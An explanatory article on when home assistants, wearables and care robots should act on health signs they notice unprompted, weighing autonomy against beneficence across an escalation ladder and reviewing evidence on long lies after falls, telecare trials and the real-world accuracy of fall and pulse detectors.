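# When a home assistant should act on health signs it noticed unprompted

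## What does it mean for an assistant to act unprompted?

A home assistant is a machine that observes a person where they live and can speak to them or send messages to others. The term covers robots, smart speakers, wearables such as watches, and AI models that run all day on a household's microphones and cameras. An autumn 2025 survey of Americans aged 50 and over by AARP, a membership organisation for that age group, found that 35% owned a home assistant and 36% owned a wearable device. Wearable ownership was 11% in 2016.

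Home assistants mostly do what someone asks, but a microphone that can pick up a request can also pick up a heavy thud, or the same question for the fifth time since breakfast. Such observations are health signs, meaning they make it more likely that a person is ill, injured or declining. They aren't proof, since the thud could have been a dropped bag of flour. An unprompted action is any step the assistant takes on a health sign without a request at that moment, from asking a question to calling an ambulance. A watch that calls for help after detecting a fall is therefore acting unprompted, even if someone switched on fall detection a year ago.

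An assistant that can act unprompted also makes a choice when it stays silent. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of proactive assistants (systems that start an exchange themselves), divides a person's day into candidate moments when the assistant either steps in or keeps quiet. The assistant has to decide whether, when and how to step in. With health signs, it must also decide whom to tell.

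### Two cases

In Case A, an 82-year-old woman is lying on her kitchen floor and does not answer. She may have had a stroke, or she may be stretching a bad back without her hearing aids in.

In Case B, for the past four months, a 76-year-old man has been repeating questions, missing bills and getting confused while following familiar recipes. Early dementia would explain the pattern, but depression, a new medicine or poor sleep might too. He has not asked anyone about it and may not have noticed.

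Two values from medical ethics apply to both cases. Autonomy is a person's right to run their own life by their own judgement, even when others think that judgement is poor. Beneficence is the duty to act for another person's good, which includes preventing harm as well as relieving it. In Case A, the two values mostly support the same action, unless the woman has left instructions against it. In Case B they may conflict, since the man can still speak for himself and might not want anyone told.

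### The escalation ladder

The assistant has six options, ordered roughly by how widely the information spreads and how hard the action is to undo.

| Rung | Cost in privacy | Cost in control | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Observation goes on, often with a stored record | The person does not know what the assistant suspects | None |
| Ask the person ("Are you okay?") | Little, unless visitors are in the room | Small: a word or a tap ends it | Seconds, though daily questions add up |
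| Tell the person | Little, unless visitors are in the room | The person chooses what to do next, but cannot choose not to have heard | Worry, perhaps a doctor's appointment |
| Tell a named contact (a relative, friend or carer chosen in advance) | Someone close learns what the person may have kept back | The contact may act without asking | A phone call, a visit, perhaps a quarrel |
| Tell a clinician | A suspicion may enter the medical record | The clinician has professional duties of their own | Appointments and tests |
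| Call emergency services | Strangers receive an address and perhaps medical details | Hard to reverse once a crew is on its way | A crew at the door, perhaps a night in hospital |

The question on the second rung is a check-in. A healthy person can answer it in a few seconds, and getting no answer is also informative.

The order is only rough, and the harm each action does depends on the person. A man who dreads what his daughter will think of his memory might mind a message to her more than an unnecessary ambulance. Monitoring is also intrusive, even if the assistant never speaks. To see the four-month pattern in Case B, it must keep four months of what the man said and did in his own kitchen.

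Research on proactive assistants usually uses a shorter ladder. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a test of assistants that see through a wearer's camera, has two levels, notifying the user and acting on the user's behalf. In its example of acting, the assistant keeps track of a running tap and a hot oven while someone cooks, then reports back only to the cook. Half of the steps on the health ladder involve telling somebody else, and those steps raise most of the ethical difficulties.

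Real systems also skip steps. *Environmental Interaction* (2026) observes that home monitoring for older adults tends to track them without involving them, with the output going to caregivers or clinicians. A system built like that can go straight from watching a person to reporting on them, without first checking in or plainly telling them what it noticed. Those are the two steps where the person can correct a mistake before it reaches anyone else, so skipping them makes the system less accurate and gives the person less control.

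### Purpose-built and general assistants

A purpose-built device detects one event or a short list of them. Someone who buys a fall detector knows what it looks for and roughly what will happen after it detects a fall, so they know what they are consenting to. A general assistant is there for music, recipes and conversation, and it comes across health signs by accident. The man in Case B agreed to have a machine answer his questions about recipes, but it isn't clear that he agreed to have it count how often he asks.

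The two overlap in practice. A smartwatch is a general-purpose device with purpose-built detectors, and makers handle consent to those detectors differently. Apple turns fall detection on automatically for users who have entered their age as 55 or over. Google leaves its Loss of Pulse Detection, which looks for a stopped pulse, off until the wearer enables it. Both features can call emergency services automatically, but an Apple wearer may never have chosen to turn the feature on.

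Carers also use general devices that weren't designed for care. Crossland's *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech* describes people using ordinary Echo speakers to remind relatives about tablets and bin days. In such homes, the person who set up the device may not be the person it hears, which weakens consent further.

General assistants may soon notice much more. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans to release a movable speaker in 2027 that may use cameras, sensors and personal data to be more proactive. Few people have the experience to judge such a device. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), a system that offers help based on data from wearable sensors, 90% of participants had never used a proactive assistant. Buying one is therefore weak evidence that someone consents to health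 monitoring.

The difference affects performance as well as consent. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested the same videos under two kinds of instruction. One stated exactly what help to give, while the other gave the system standing responsibilities without naming the event to look for. Timing was worse with the broader instruction. A general assistant told to "look after him" has this broader kind of instruction, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a house.

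### Sudden and slow signs

Minutes count when a sign is sudden, such as a collapse. The extreme case is a stopped heart. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, cite an estimate that half to three quarters of people whose hearts stop outside hospital have no witness.

Apple and Google have set specific delays before their watches call for help. After a hard fall, an Apple Watch taps the wrist and sounds an alarm. If the wearer stays immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown and then calls emergency services. It messages the wearer's emergency contacts only after that call. The Pixel Watch waits through about 30 seconds of stillness, then sounds an alarm for about a minute before calling (Unadkat and Shi, 2023, *Google Pixel Watch can now detect when you fall*), so the total is roughly 90 seconds for either watch. For a lost pulse,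 Google allows about 15 seconds for a check-in and 20 for the countdown. Movement cancels the check-in automatically, but once the countdown starts, the wearer has to tap the screen to stop it.

When a sign develops slowly, another week of watching makes little difference. One missed bill means almost nothing, so the sign in Case B exists only as a pattern. Unlike in Case A, the assistant could also wait for a quiet morning, raise the matter with the man, and let him think about it before anyone else hears about it.

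The two kinds differ in how much harm a delay would do, which doesn't always match how long a sensor takes to detect the problem. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a scheme in Luyang District, in the Chinese city of Hefei, that has fitted simple sensors in the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone. A community worker gets an alert when a resident's door has shown no activity for more than 24 hours. If the woman in Case A lived there and fell just after coming home, her emergency would be sudden, but the only sign of it would take a day to appear. A slow problem can also become an emergency if, for example, the man who loses his place in a recipe leaves the gas on one evening.

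### How to read a detector's accuracy

Four measures describe how well a detector works. To see how they relate, suppose a device monitors 1,000 people in their eighties for a month. Twenty of them fall and cannot get up. The device raises an alarm for 67 people.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell and could not get up | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Did not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

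Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The base rate is how common the event is among the people watched before any sign appears, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

A detector that catches 90% of falls and is right about 95% of the people who didn't fall still mostly raises false alarms when few people fall. Here, 980 people had no fall, and wrongly flagging 5% of them produces 49 false alarms, more than the true alarms from the small group who did fall.

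If 10,000 younger people use the same device, and their base rate is a tenth as high, 20 again fall and the device catches 18. But 5% of the other 9,980 is 499 false alarms, so positive predictive value drops to about 3.5%, or one real alarm in 29. People who buy a purpose-built fall detector often have a reason, such as an earlier fall, which raises the base rate among them. A general assistant that listens in every household has a lower base rate because it mostly listens to people who are fine.

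A detector can also give few false alarms simply because it rarely responds. In the *Proactive Physical AI* experiments, a rival system, Dispider, made fewer unwarranted responses in one condition, but it also failed to respond when it should have, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 1.09%. The harm from unwarranted responses depends on what the assistant does, since 49 needless questions in a month would be a nuisance, but sending that many needless ambulances would seriously strain a city's crews.

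### What is in homes in late 2026

Watches act most independently, since Apple's and Google's can call emergency services without a human decision. Room sensors and appliances generally alert only a relative or carer. Vayyar Care, a wall-mounted radar described in Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home*, identifies falls without a camera and can flag that someone has been on the floor too long, even after a fall too gentle to set off an alarm. Samsung (2026) sells a Family Care service that notifies a caregiver when a relative's home shows no activity for a set period, and the caregiver can then send a robot vacuum with a camera to look. The newest speakers and displays from Amazon (2026) are general assistants, and such devices mainly give reminders and place calls on command. Home robots that are both helpful and lifelike remain mostly out of reach, according to ABC News'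 *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), though a wheeled robot in a New Hampshire pilot prompts a man with dementia to eat lunch and drink water. According to Knutsson (2026), in *AI robot for seniors can alert family after a call for help*, Tuya Smart's Doova robot rolls to an older person who calls for help and connects family by live video. 凤凰网's *涂鸦智能展示Doova家庭陪伴机器人，面向独居老人场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a linked watch or wristband can trigger the alarm when it detects something abnormal and the person cannot call out. Tuya has not yet set a price or a launch date. Fewer products address Case B. In January Samsung demonstrated software that looks for cognitive decline in speech, typing and gait and alerts designated caregivers, according to Samsung's *[CES 2026] A Care Companion for Family Health and Safety* (2026). Android Authority reported plans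 for a beta version in select markets, without a date, and in July Samsung (2026) announced a study with the University of California, San Francisco to find out which signals from its wearables predict such decline. None of these companies describes a product that sends an unprompted message to the person's own doctor.

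## What harm could an assistant that watches prevent?

Someone who falls alone and can't get up may lie on a hard floor for hours, which can itself cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and sometimes death. Being stuck on the floor for an hour or more after a fall is called a long lie. It is the harm that an assistant in Case A has the best chance of preventing.

### Time on the floor

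Long lies are common among the very old. For *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year or until they died. Some lived in ordinary homes, others in care homes or in sheltered housing, where a warden is on call. Participants or their carers reported falls by phone or in a weekly letter. The researchers asked how long the person had been on the floor and checked with a second informant where they could.

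Over the year, 66 of the 110 people fell a total of 265 times, and they were alone for 82% of those falls. Fifty-three of the 66 were unable to get up without help at least once, and 20 had at least one long lie. Twenty-six falls left someone on the floor for more than two hours. Nobody saw any of the falls that led to a long lie. The problem seems smaller at younger ages. Fleming and Brayne cite an earlier British survey in which 16% of over-65s who fell at home lay there for more than an hour.

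Long lies also went with worse outcomes. The odds of a serious injury were about four times as high for the 20 people who had a long lie as for the others who fell, and 12 of the 20 went into hospital because of a fall during the year. Of the 15 who weren't already living in care, 8 had moved into a care home by the end of the study, though the link between long lies and moving into care was no longer statistically significant once Fleming and Brayne adjusted for age, sex and mobility.

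An injury can cause a long lie as well as result from one. A woman who breaks her hip in a fall, for example, may be unable to get up. If an assistant called for help after two minutes, she would avoid hours on the floor but would still have the fracture.

*Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (1996) covers a wider range of emergencies. Over 12 weeks, San Francisco's paramedics recorded 387 incidents in which they found someone helpless or dead at home. The median age was 73. In 23% of cases the person was found dead, and in another 5% the person died in hospital. Of the survivors, 62% could not return to living independently.

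Mortality was 12% for people who had been helpless for less than an hour and 67% for those who had been helpless for more than three days. Faster help would presumably have saved some of the people who waited for days, but the figures can't show how many, because the most seriously ill probably tend to wait longest. Someone with a massive stroke, for example, can't call out. Total mortality also includes people who died before the paramedics arrived, some of whom may have died within minutes of collapsing.

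These incidents became much more frequent with age. The yearly rate was 3 per 1,000 people aged 60 to 64 and 27 per 1,000 people aged 85 and over. Among men aged 85 and over who lived alone, it was 123 per 1,000, or about one incident a year for every eight men.

### Why people don't press the button

Pendant alarms have offered a remedy for this for decades. The wearer presses a button on a pendant round the neck to be connected to a call centre. Care homes and sheltered flats often have call bells or pull cords as well.

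In the Cambridge study, participants fell alone and couldn't get up 143 times, and in 141 of those falls they had a pendant or a call bell. They didn't use it in 113 of the 141. Thirty-eight of the 141 falls led to long lies, and in 37 of these nobody had set off the alarm.

When people did use the alarm, only one or perhaps two of those 28 falls led to a long lie. In one case, a care home resident took more than an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell. The comparison makes alarms look slightly more effective than they are, because a person who can find and press a button is probably more alert than one who can't.

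Heinbüchner, Hautzinger and colleagues (2010) interviewed 52 owners of pendant alarms in and around Stuttgart for *Satisfaction and use of personal emergency response systems*. The owners rated their alarms 90 out of 100 on average, but 14 of them never wore the button when alone at home and only 7 wore it day and night. Fifteen had fallen while alone in the previous three months, and 13 of those were on the floor for more than five minutes. Eleven of the 13 did not press the button. Most of those who gave a reason wanted to stay independent and manage on their own. One was waiting for somebody to come, and one didn't think of the alarm.

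The sample is small, and only a fifth of the customers the researchers contacted took part. But the study excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, so most of these owners probably could have pressed the button but chose not to.

The Cambridge participants gave a wider range of reasons. One had taken the pendant off for bed, fell while undressing, and lay on the floor all night with the alarm out of reach on the bedside table. Help came in the morning, when someone delivering a newspaper heard a voice through the doorbell intercom. A man's pendant failed because of a power cut the day before. A confused woman wrongly believed she had set off her alarm. Another woman was wearing hers but chose not to use it because she feared ending up in hospital.

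An assistant that notices falls by itself would have helped the person whose pendant was on the bedside table, but it might have made the call that the woman who feared hospital had decided against. A check-in suits both of them. The person without the pendant could have asked for help or failed to answer, and the woman could have said that she was managing.

Memory problems make buttons much less useful. In Cambridge, severe cognitive impairment multiplied the odds of a long lie by about eight after adjustment, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 31. No other personal characteristic predicted long lies. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of research on pendants, reports that confused people are less likely to use them, and that some users forget to put the pendant on or that they are wearing it. If the man in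 Case B gets worse, he will be among the people a button helps least. Fleming and Brayne suggested automatic fall detectors for this group in 2008.

A watch with fall detection solves only part of the problem, because people take off watches at night, just as they do pendants. A wall radar or a speaker that detects a thud doesn't depend on what someone is wearing, but it covers only the rooms that have one.

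Falls also account for less than half of the incidents in which pendant owners call for help. *Healthcare utilization in older patients using personal emergency response systems* breaks down 4,231 incidents from the alarm records of American patients. Falls made up 43%, and symptoms such as pain, breathing trouble, dizziness and confusion another 43%. All of these callers were well enough to raise the alarm. A device that detects only falls wouldn't help someone with the same symptoms who can't reach a button, but a general assistant that can hold a conversation might.

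### Does monitoring change what happens to people?

If long lies do harm and people don't press buttons, sensors that raise the alarm by themselves ought to help. The Whole Systems Demonstrator, a government programme in England, tested this in a large trial of telecare, in which devices in the home report to a monitoring centre.

*Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) analysed 2,426 people with social care needs, with an average age of 75, in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. The researchers randomised whole general practices, so whether patients got telecare depended on which practice they belonged to. Telecare participants received a base unit and a pendant, plus other devices such as bed sensors, fall detectors and gas alarms, about four each on average. A monitoring centre watched for alerts around the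 clock.

Over the next 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group went into hospital at least once, compared with 49.2% of the control group. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The difference became statistically significant under one method of adjusting for differences between the groups but not under another. Death rates were almost equal, at 8.7% and 8.9%, as were rates of moving into permanent residential or nursing care, at 3.1% and 3.2%.

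This result is disappointing for telecare, but it is weaker evidence against an assistant that watches for collapses. Only 23% of the telecare group had a fall detector. People in the control group could already have a pendant, so the trial mostly measured the effect of the additional sensors.

Hospital admission is also a poor measure of rescue, because a woman whom a sensor finds ten minutes after she breaks her hip still goes to hospital. Rescues are rare compared with admissions. At the San Francisco rate for people aged 85 and over, a group the size of the telecare arm would have about 32 incidents a year, and most people in that arm were younger. About 557 people in the arm were admitted to hospital for any reason. If telecare had prevented all 32 incidents, and each would have led to an admission, the share of people admitted would have fallen by less than three percentage points,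 too little for this trial to distinguish from chance. The trial's margin of error for deaths ran from 28% fewer to 23% more.

Later trials have also failed to find a clear benefit. England's ATTILA trial enrolled 495 people with dementia. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* describes its two groups: one received whatever devices and response services a professional assessment recommended, while the other could have only a pendant, a key safe, and smoke or carbon monoxide alarms that nobody monitored. The full package did not significantly delay moves into care. People who received it also had fewer quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines length and quality of life) over two years, based on participants' own ratings.

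*Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability to Stay* (Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in two Canadian provinces. It included 313 pairs, fewer than the planned 480, each with an older person and a relative or friend who cared for them. Homes in the monitored group had some mix of motion sensors, door contacts, pressure mats, cameras and fall pendants. When something unusual happened, the system messaged or phoned the carer, who decided what to do. This corresponds to going to a named contact on the escalation ladder. In Ontario, more than 80% of the carers lived with the person, so the alerts may often have covered things they could already see.

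A Berlin study, *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025), compared 180 people who had a monitoring system with 708 similar people who did not. The system had eight motion sensors and a necklace that detected falls and alerted a call centre. Social service staff also looked at each participant's sensor data every day and could phone if the pattern seemed odd. The groups were not assigned at random, since the people with sensors had answered an invitation that most recipients ignored. Of those with sensors, 82% had no officially recognised need for care.

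| Study | Monitored and comparison groups | Outcome | Monitored group relative to comparison group (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steventon and colleagues | 1,190 and 1,236 | Odds of a hospital admission | 0.90 (0.75 to 1.07) |
| Donelle and colleagues, Ontario | 60 and 114 | Rate of becoming unable to return home | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.4) |
| Donelle and colleagues, Nova Scotia | 45 and 94 | Rate of becoming unable to return home | 1.1 (0.3 to 3.7) |
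| Zoellick and colleagues | 180 and 708 | Rate of emergency contacts | 0.89 (0.62 to 1.28) |
| Zoellick and colleagues | 180 and 708 | Rate of hospital stays | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.60) |

In the last column, 1 means no difference, and below 1 means the monitored group did better. Every range includes 1. The Canadian ranges are so wide that monitoring could have more than halved the rate of leaving home for good or raised it substantially.

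The Berlin study also offers a little evidence on slow signs like those in Case B. Over the year, the daily check of sensor data led to 14 alerts about unusual patterns, and none of them needed action. Fourteen is a small number, and motion sensors can't detect a man asking the same question five times, but the result doesn't support the idea that watching for changes in routine catches illness early.

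None of the studies in the table measured time on the floor, which is what an automatic alarm should change most directly. In interviews for *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, staff, relatives and users said sensors shortened long lies. One woman credited them with letting her father, who refused all home help, go on living alone with rapidly worsening dementia. The claim about long lies is plausible, given how well the Cambridge alarms worked when people set them off, but interviews can't show how long anyone would have lain on the floor without sensors.

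### Robots and alert schemes in real homes

The evidence on newer devices is thinner. ElliQ, a talking companion for older people who live alone, looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It starts conversations, keeps track of medicines and can notify a carer if the user isn't feeling well, which puts it at the same level as the Canadian sensors. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes its pilots in New York State from 2022 and Washington State from 2024. Washington's Medicaid programme, which provides public health cover for people on low incomes, began paying for ElliQ in 2026. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, and the paper examines the company's ethical guidelines rather than users' health. According to the paper, no datasets yet follow older people's use of AI tools over time.

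The company's best-known figure, relayed by the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026), is that 95% of participants in ElliQ programmes felt less lonely. It is based on users' own reports and doesn't measure falls or other emergencies. In October 2026 UTMB was still recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The study mainly examines how people use ElliQ and whether it fits into their day, so it is unlikely to settle whether the device prevents harm.

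The robot in the New Hampshire pilot, a Stretch 4, does less on the health ladder. It works in the home of one couple, both 59. Brian Marquis has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and his wife Brenda looks after him from a motorised wheelchair. They had struggled to find enough home care workers. According to ABC News, the robot comes out several times a day, and besides the mealtime reminders it offers Brian an exercise video. It asks him a question and waits for a yes or no. This resembles a check-in, but it is part of his routine and not a response to a health sign. ABC News describes no emergency. The case is only an anecdote, but it shows that a robot can become part of daily life in a home where human help is scarce.

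Hefei's scheme escalates further and involves people the ladder doesn't include. An alert from a door sensor or smoke detector can bring in relatives, community workers and community officials in a three-tier response. People's Daily Online reports around a dozen alerts a day from the 600 or so homes, or about one alert per home every seven weeks. Zhao Fei, a district official responsible for the programme, says that inspections by people alone could hardly find such risks. The figures count alerts that staff handled, so they don't show how many residents were in trouble.

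A door sensor that waits 24 hours before raising an alarm can't prevent a long lie, but it can prevent a second and third day on the floor. In San Francisco, two thirds of the people who had been helpless for more than three days died. A cheap door sensor may be quite good for this purpose, but the waiting time would need to be different for a resident who goes out every day and one who rarely does.

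Older people seem to want this kind of help. Kyung Hee University in South Korea asked 104 people aged 65 and over what they would want from AI that can act physically. Emergencies and safety came top, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). About a third wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed, and nearly as many wanted help with wandering or with lapses such as leaving the gas on. Thirty per cent worried that fewer people would visit them. If that happened, a monitoring system could make some people wait longer for help after a fall, because visitors also find people on the floor.

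### Why a count of rescues can't show benefit

An alarm service in Berlin helped 22 people in a year. Fourteen of them went to hospital and the other eight needed some assistance at home. But Zoellick and colleagues found that 708 people without the system ended up in emergency care and in hospital about as often as those with it. Some of the 22 would have reached help by phone or through a visitor, and any benefit to the rest may have been too small to show up among the 180 people with the system.

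If a perfect detector had been running in the room of every participant in the Cambridge study, it would have picked up all 143 falls in which someone was alone and couldn't get up, and its operator could have reported 143 rescues. But in 93 of those cases, somebody got the person off the floor within an hour even without a detector. Another 40 were long lies, of more than an hour, and in 10 nobody knew how long the wait had been. The detector would therefore have cut short between 40 and 50 long lies, about a third of the 143. Shortening a wait from 40 minutes to 10 also helps, but less than "rescue" suggests.

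The share of falls that become long lies depends heavily on where people live. Staff in care homes usually found residents fairly quickly. In ordinary homes, 42% to 56% of these falls became long lies, depending on how one counts the unknown cases. A detector can therefore do more for an older person living alone than for someone in a care home, even if the operators in both settings report the same number of rescues.

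A rescue count also leaves out the falls that the detector missed and any harm from false alarms. Comparing the same people before and after they get a device can mislead too, because people often enter a study when their health is unusually poor and improve anyway. In an Ontario trial, 31 of 37 monitored people visited an emergency department in the year before they joined, and 24 did in the year after. Among people without the sensors, the number went from 50 to 47 out of 71. Donelle and colleagues tested the change within each group separately, and with 37 people in the monitored group, the difference between the two trends could be luck.

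A better trial would give automatic detection to a random half of the participants and measure how long people in both groups spend on the floor, using phone calls and visits as Fleming and Brayne did. In Cambridge, 18% of participants had a long lie within a year. If detection halved that, a standard calculation suggests that about 225 people in each group would give an 80% chance of seeing the difference, before allowing for deaths and dropouts. That is under a fifth of the group size in the Whole Systems Demonstrator. People in their eighties have fewer long lies than people in their nineties, so a trial with them would need more participants. A district starting a scheme like Hefei's could run part of such a trial by choosing at random which homes receive their sensors in the first year and which in the second.

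## How often would it be wrong?

Fall detectors that score close to 100% in laboratories miss many real falls and can raise false alarms every day. Developers usually test them on volunteers who fall on purpose, because real falls are hard to record. Recording 100 real falls would take about 300 person-years of monitoring, according to *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012).

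In a test on recordings of 29 real falls, 13 published fall-detection algorithms caught 57% of the falls on average. Most of the falls came from people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease similar to Parkinson's that impairs balance. Each person wore an accelerometer, which measures sudden changes in movement, on the lower back. On full-day recordings from three of the patients, the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

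One algorithm had scored 100% for both sensitivity and specificity in its developers' tests. On the real falls, its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 97%, with about five false alarms a day. A specificity of 97% can still mean many false alarms, because the researchers scored the recordings minute by minute. Two days contain 2,880 minutes, so a detector could raise 100 false alarms in two days and still be correct for about 96% of the minutes.

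The developers had set their thresholds using staged falls, often by healthy people landing on mats. Real patients landed on their knees or buttocks, hit a wall on the way down, or ended up on a bed, so the impact was often weaker than the thresholds required. Looser thresholds catch these falls but also trigger alarms when someone sits down. Two algorithms tuned to catch every fall raised 22 to 85 false alarms a day. A stricter family of algorithms raised fewer than nine a day but caught fewer than 55% of the falls.

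Developers still test in much the same way. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, describes wearables that scored 95% to 100% on simulated falls, but most of the systems it covers were tested on healthy volunteers. The scoring can also mislead. *costream* (2025) compared tests on short, pre-cut recordings with tests on continuous ones, and different methods did best in 6 of 20 configurations. Only the continuous test gives the number of false alarms per hour, which is what a household would notice.

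### Recent results outside the laboratory

*Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (2025) describes a trial in which eight people aged 60 to 92 used a smartwatch and phone for fall detection at home, three hours a day for three days. Four used software trained on younger people's movements and averaged 15 to 21 false alarms per three-hour day. The other four used a version retrained on mistakes reported by ten students and averaged two to four. Retraining probably helped, but the two versions were tested on different people and the groups were tiny.

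Other wearables have done better. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 review, describes a home system that caught 92% of falls and raised 0.65 false alarms a day, or four to five a week. An older study, *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, recorded 15,500 hours of real use by 16 older people. The sensor caught 12 of 15 falls and raised about one false alarm per 20 hours of wear.

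The best recent evidence on cameras comes from a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's and similar diseases. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven residents monitored by ceiling-mounted depth cameras, which measure the distance to objects. Two researchers reviewed the video and found 74 falls. The system had caught 39 of them, while the facility's staff had recorded only 21. About 45% of the system's alerts were for real falls, which implies about 47 false alerts in 267 days of observation.

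That 45% depends on the residents falling unusually often, about once every three and a half days. If the same camera watched someone who falls once a year and raised false alerts just as often, it would give about 66 false alerts a year and catch the fall about half the time. Only about one alert in 125 would be real. The false-alert rate might be lower for someone who moves more steadily, but it would have to be far lower for most alerts to be real.

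Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a system closer to a general assistant. Their company, Senecta, is developing a monitor with a thermal camera and a microphone. When movement or noise passes a set level, the device sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general AI model from Google, and asks whether someone fell. If the model answers yes, a spoken check-in begins. During 76 hours of ordinary life in one room, the model reviewed 395 clips and never wrongly reported a fall. But it caught only four of the nine staged falls visible to the camera.

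Most of the misses came from a sentence in the model's instructions saying that a person who drops out of view has not fallen. The model applied this even to people lying at the edge of the picture. Without that sentence, it caught all nine visible falls and 13 of 15 that ended out of sight, and still raised no false alarm on a sample of 73 ordinary clips, but it mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls. With the original instructions, it reported none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor. An assistant with those instructions would miss the woman in Case A if its clip began after she fell.

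Junca and Junca also tried two conventional detectors, which had caught 100% and 94% of falls in laboratory recordings. In the occupied room, the detectors gave 14 and 24 false alarms a day, respectively.

| Detector | Falls caught | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Watch and phone, 3 hours a day (*Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*) | Not measured at home | 450 to 630; 60 to 120 with the retrained model |
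| Wearable for multiple sclerosis (*Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*) | 92% | About 20 |
| Body-worn sensor, assuming 15 hours a day (*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*) | 12 of 15 | About 22 |
| Depth camera in a care facility (Kamo and colleagues) | 39 of 74 | About 5 |
| Thermal camera with a general AI model (Junca and Junca) | 4 of 9 staged falls in view | None seen; up to about 35 possible |
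| Thermal camera with conventional detectors (Junca and Junca) | 6 and 7 of 9 staged falls in view | About 430 and 720 |

The general model raised no false alarms, but the test covered only three days of footage, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2 a day. Still, the gap between it and the conventional detectors in the same room is too large to be luck.

Some published rates can't go in the table. *TaFall* (2026) describes a thermal sensor that ran for 27 days in four rooms at two care facilities, with a false-alarm rate of 0.00126%. That rate is a share of the samples the system judged. At one judgement a second, it would mean about one false alarm a day, and at 20 a second about 22, although many of those could belong to the same incident. *TaFall* warns that a rate of 2% can produce dozens of unnecessary alerts a day.

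Radar is even harder to assess. Many radar detectors have been tested only on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins, according to *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026). Suffolk County Council's leaflet for residents, *The Cassius Radar Sensor* (2022), warns that pets may set off false alarms and that wheelchair users have a slightly higher chance of them, but it gives no rate. In a hospital trial, *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, radar produced fewer daily warnings than a contact mat. Those warnings meant that a patient was getting out of bed, so they are little help in judging how well radar detects falls at home.

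The same software can perform worse in daily life than in hospital. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, describes an Apple Watch algorithm for detecting convulsive seizures. It caught all 19 seizures in hospital monitoring units and all 10 in daily life. But false alarms rose from 0.05 a day in hospital to 0.13 a day outside it, and the share of alarms that were real fell from 68% to 22%.

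### Loss of Pulse Detection

A false fall alarm often leads only to a question or a message to a carer. Google's Loss of Pulse Detection calls emergency services, so it has to be wrong much less often.

The watch shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which changes as blood pulses through the skin. Before it contacts anyone, it applies three tests. First, the pulsing part of the signal must drop suddenly while the wearer is still. Second, a machine-learning model estimates how likely it is that the pulse has stopped. Third, the watch turns on extra lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse it may have missed.

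If all three tests point to a lost pulse, the watch begins its check-in and countdown, first vibrating and then adding a loud sound. After 35 seconds without a response, it tries to call emergency services.

Because Google couldn't wait for real cardiac arrests, it tested its smartwatch's loss-of-pulse detection by using a tourniquet to cut off blood flow to volunteers' arms. The researchers had first checked that the signal at the wrist looked similar in patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped while testing implanted defibrillators. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the watch caught 67.23% of the simulated arrests, so it missed about a third even under test conditions. The product's instructions, Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), give 69.3% for one group of 135 users, and 64.5% after an adjustment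 for performance following a simulated collapse.

There is still little evidence from real arrests. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026), in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, put a Samsung watch on an 82-year-old man who was dying in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. Their algorithm, applied to the recording afterwards, correctly identified when his circulation failed. This shows that a watch can detect a real arrest, but detection is easier in a sedated man lying still in hospital than in someone who collapses in a kitchen.

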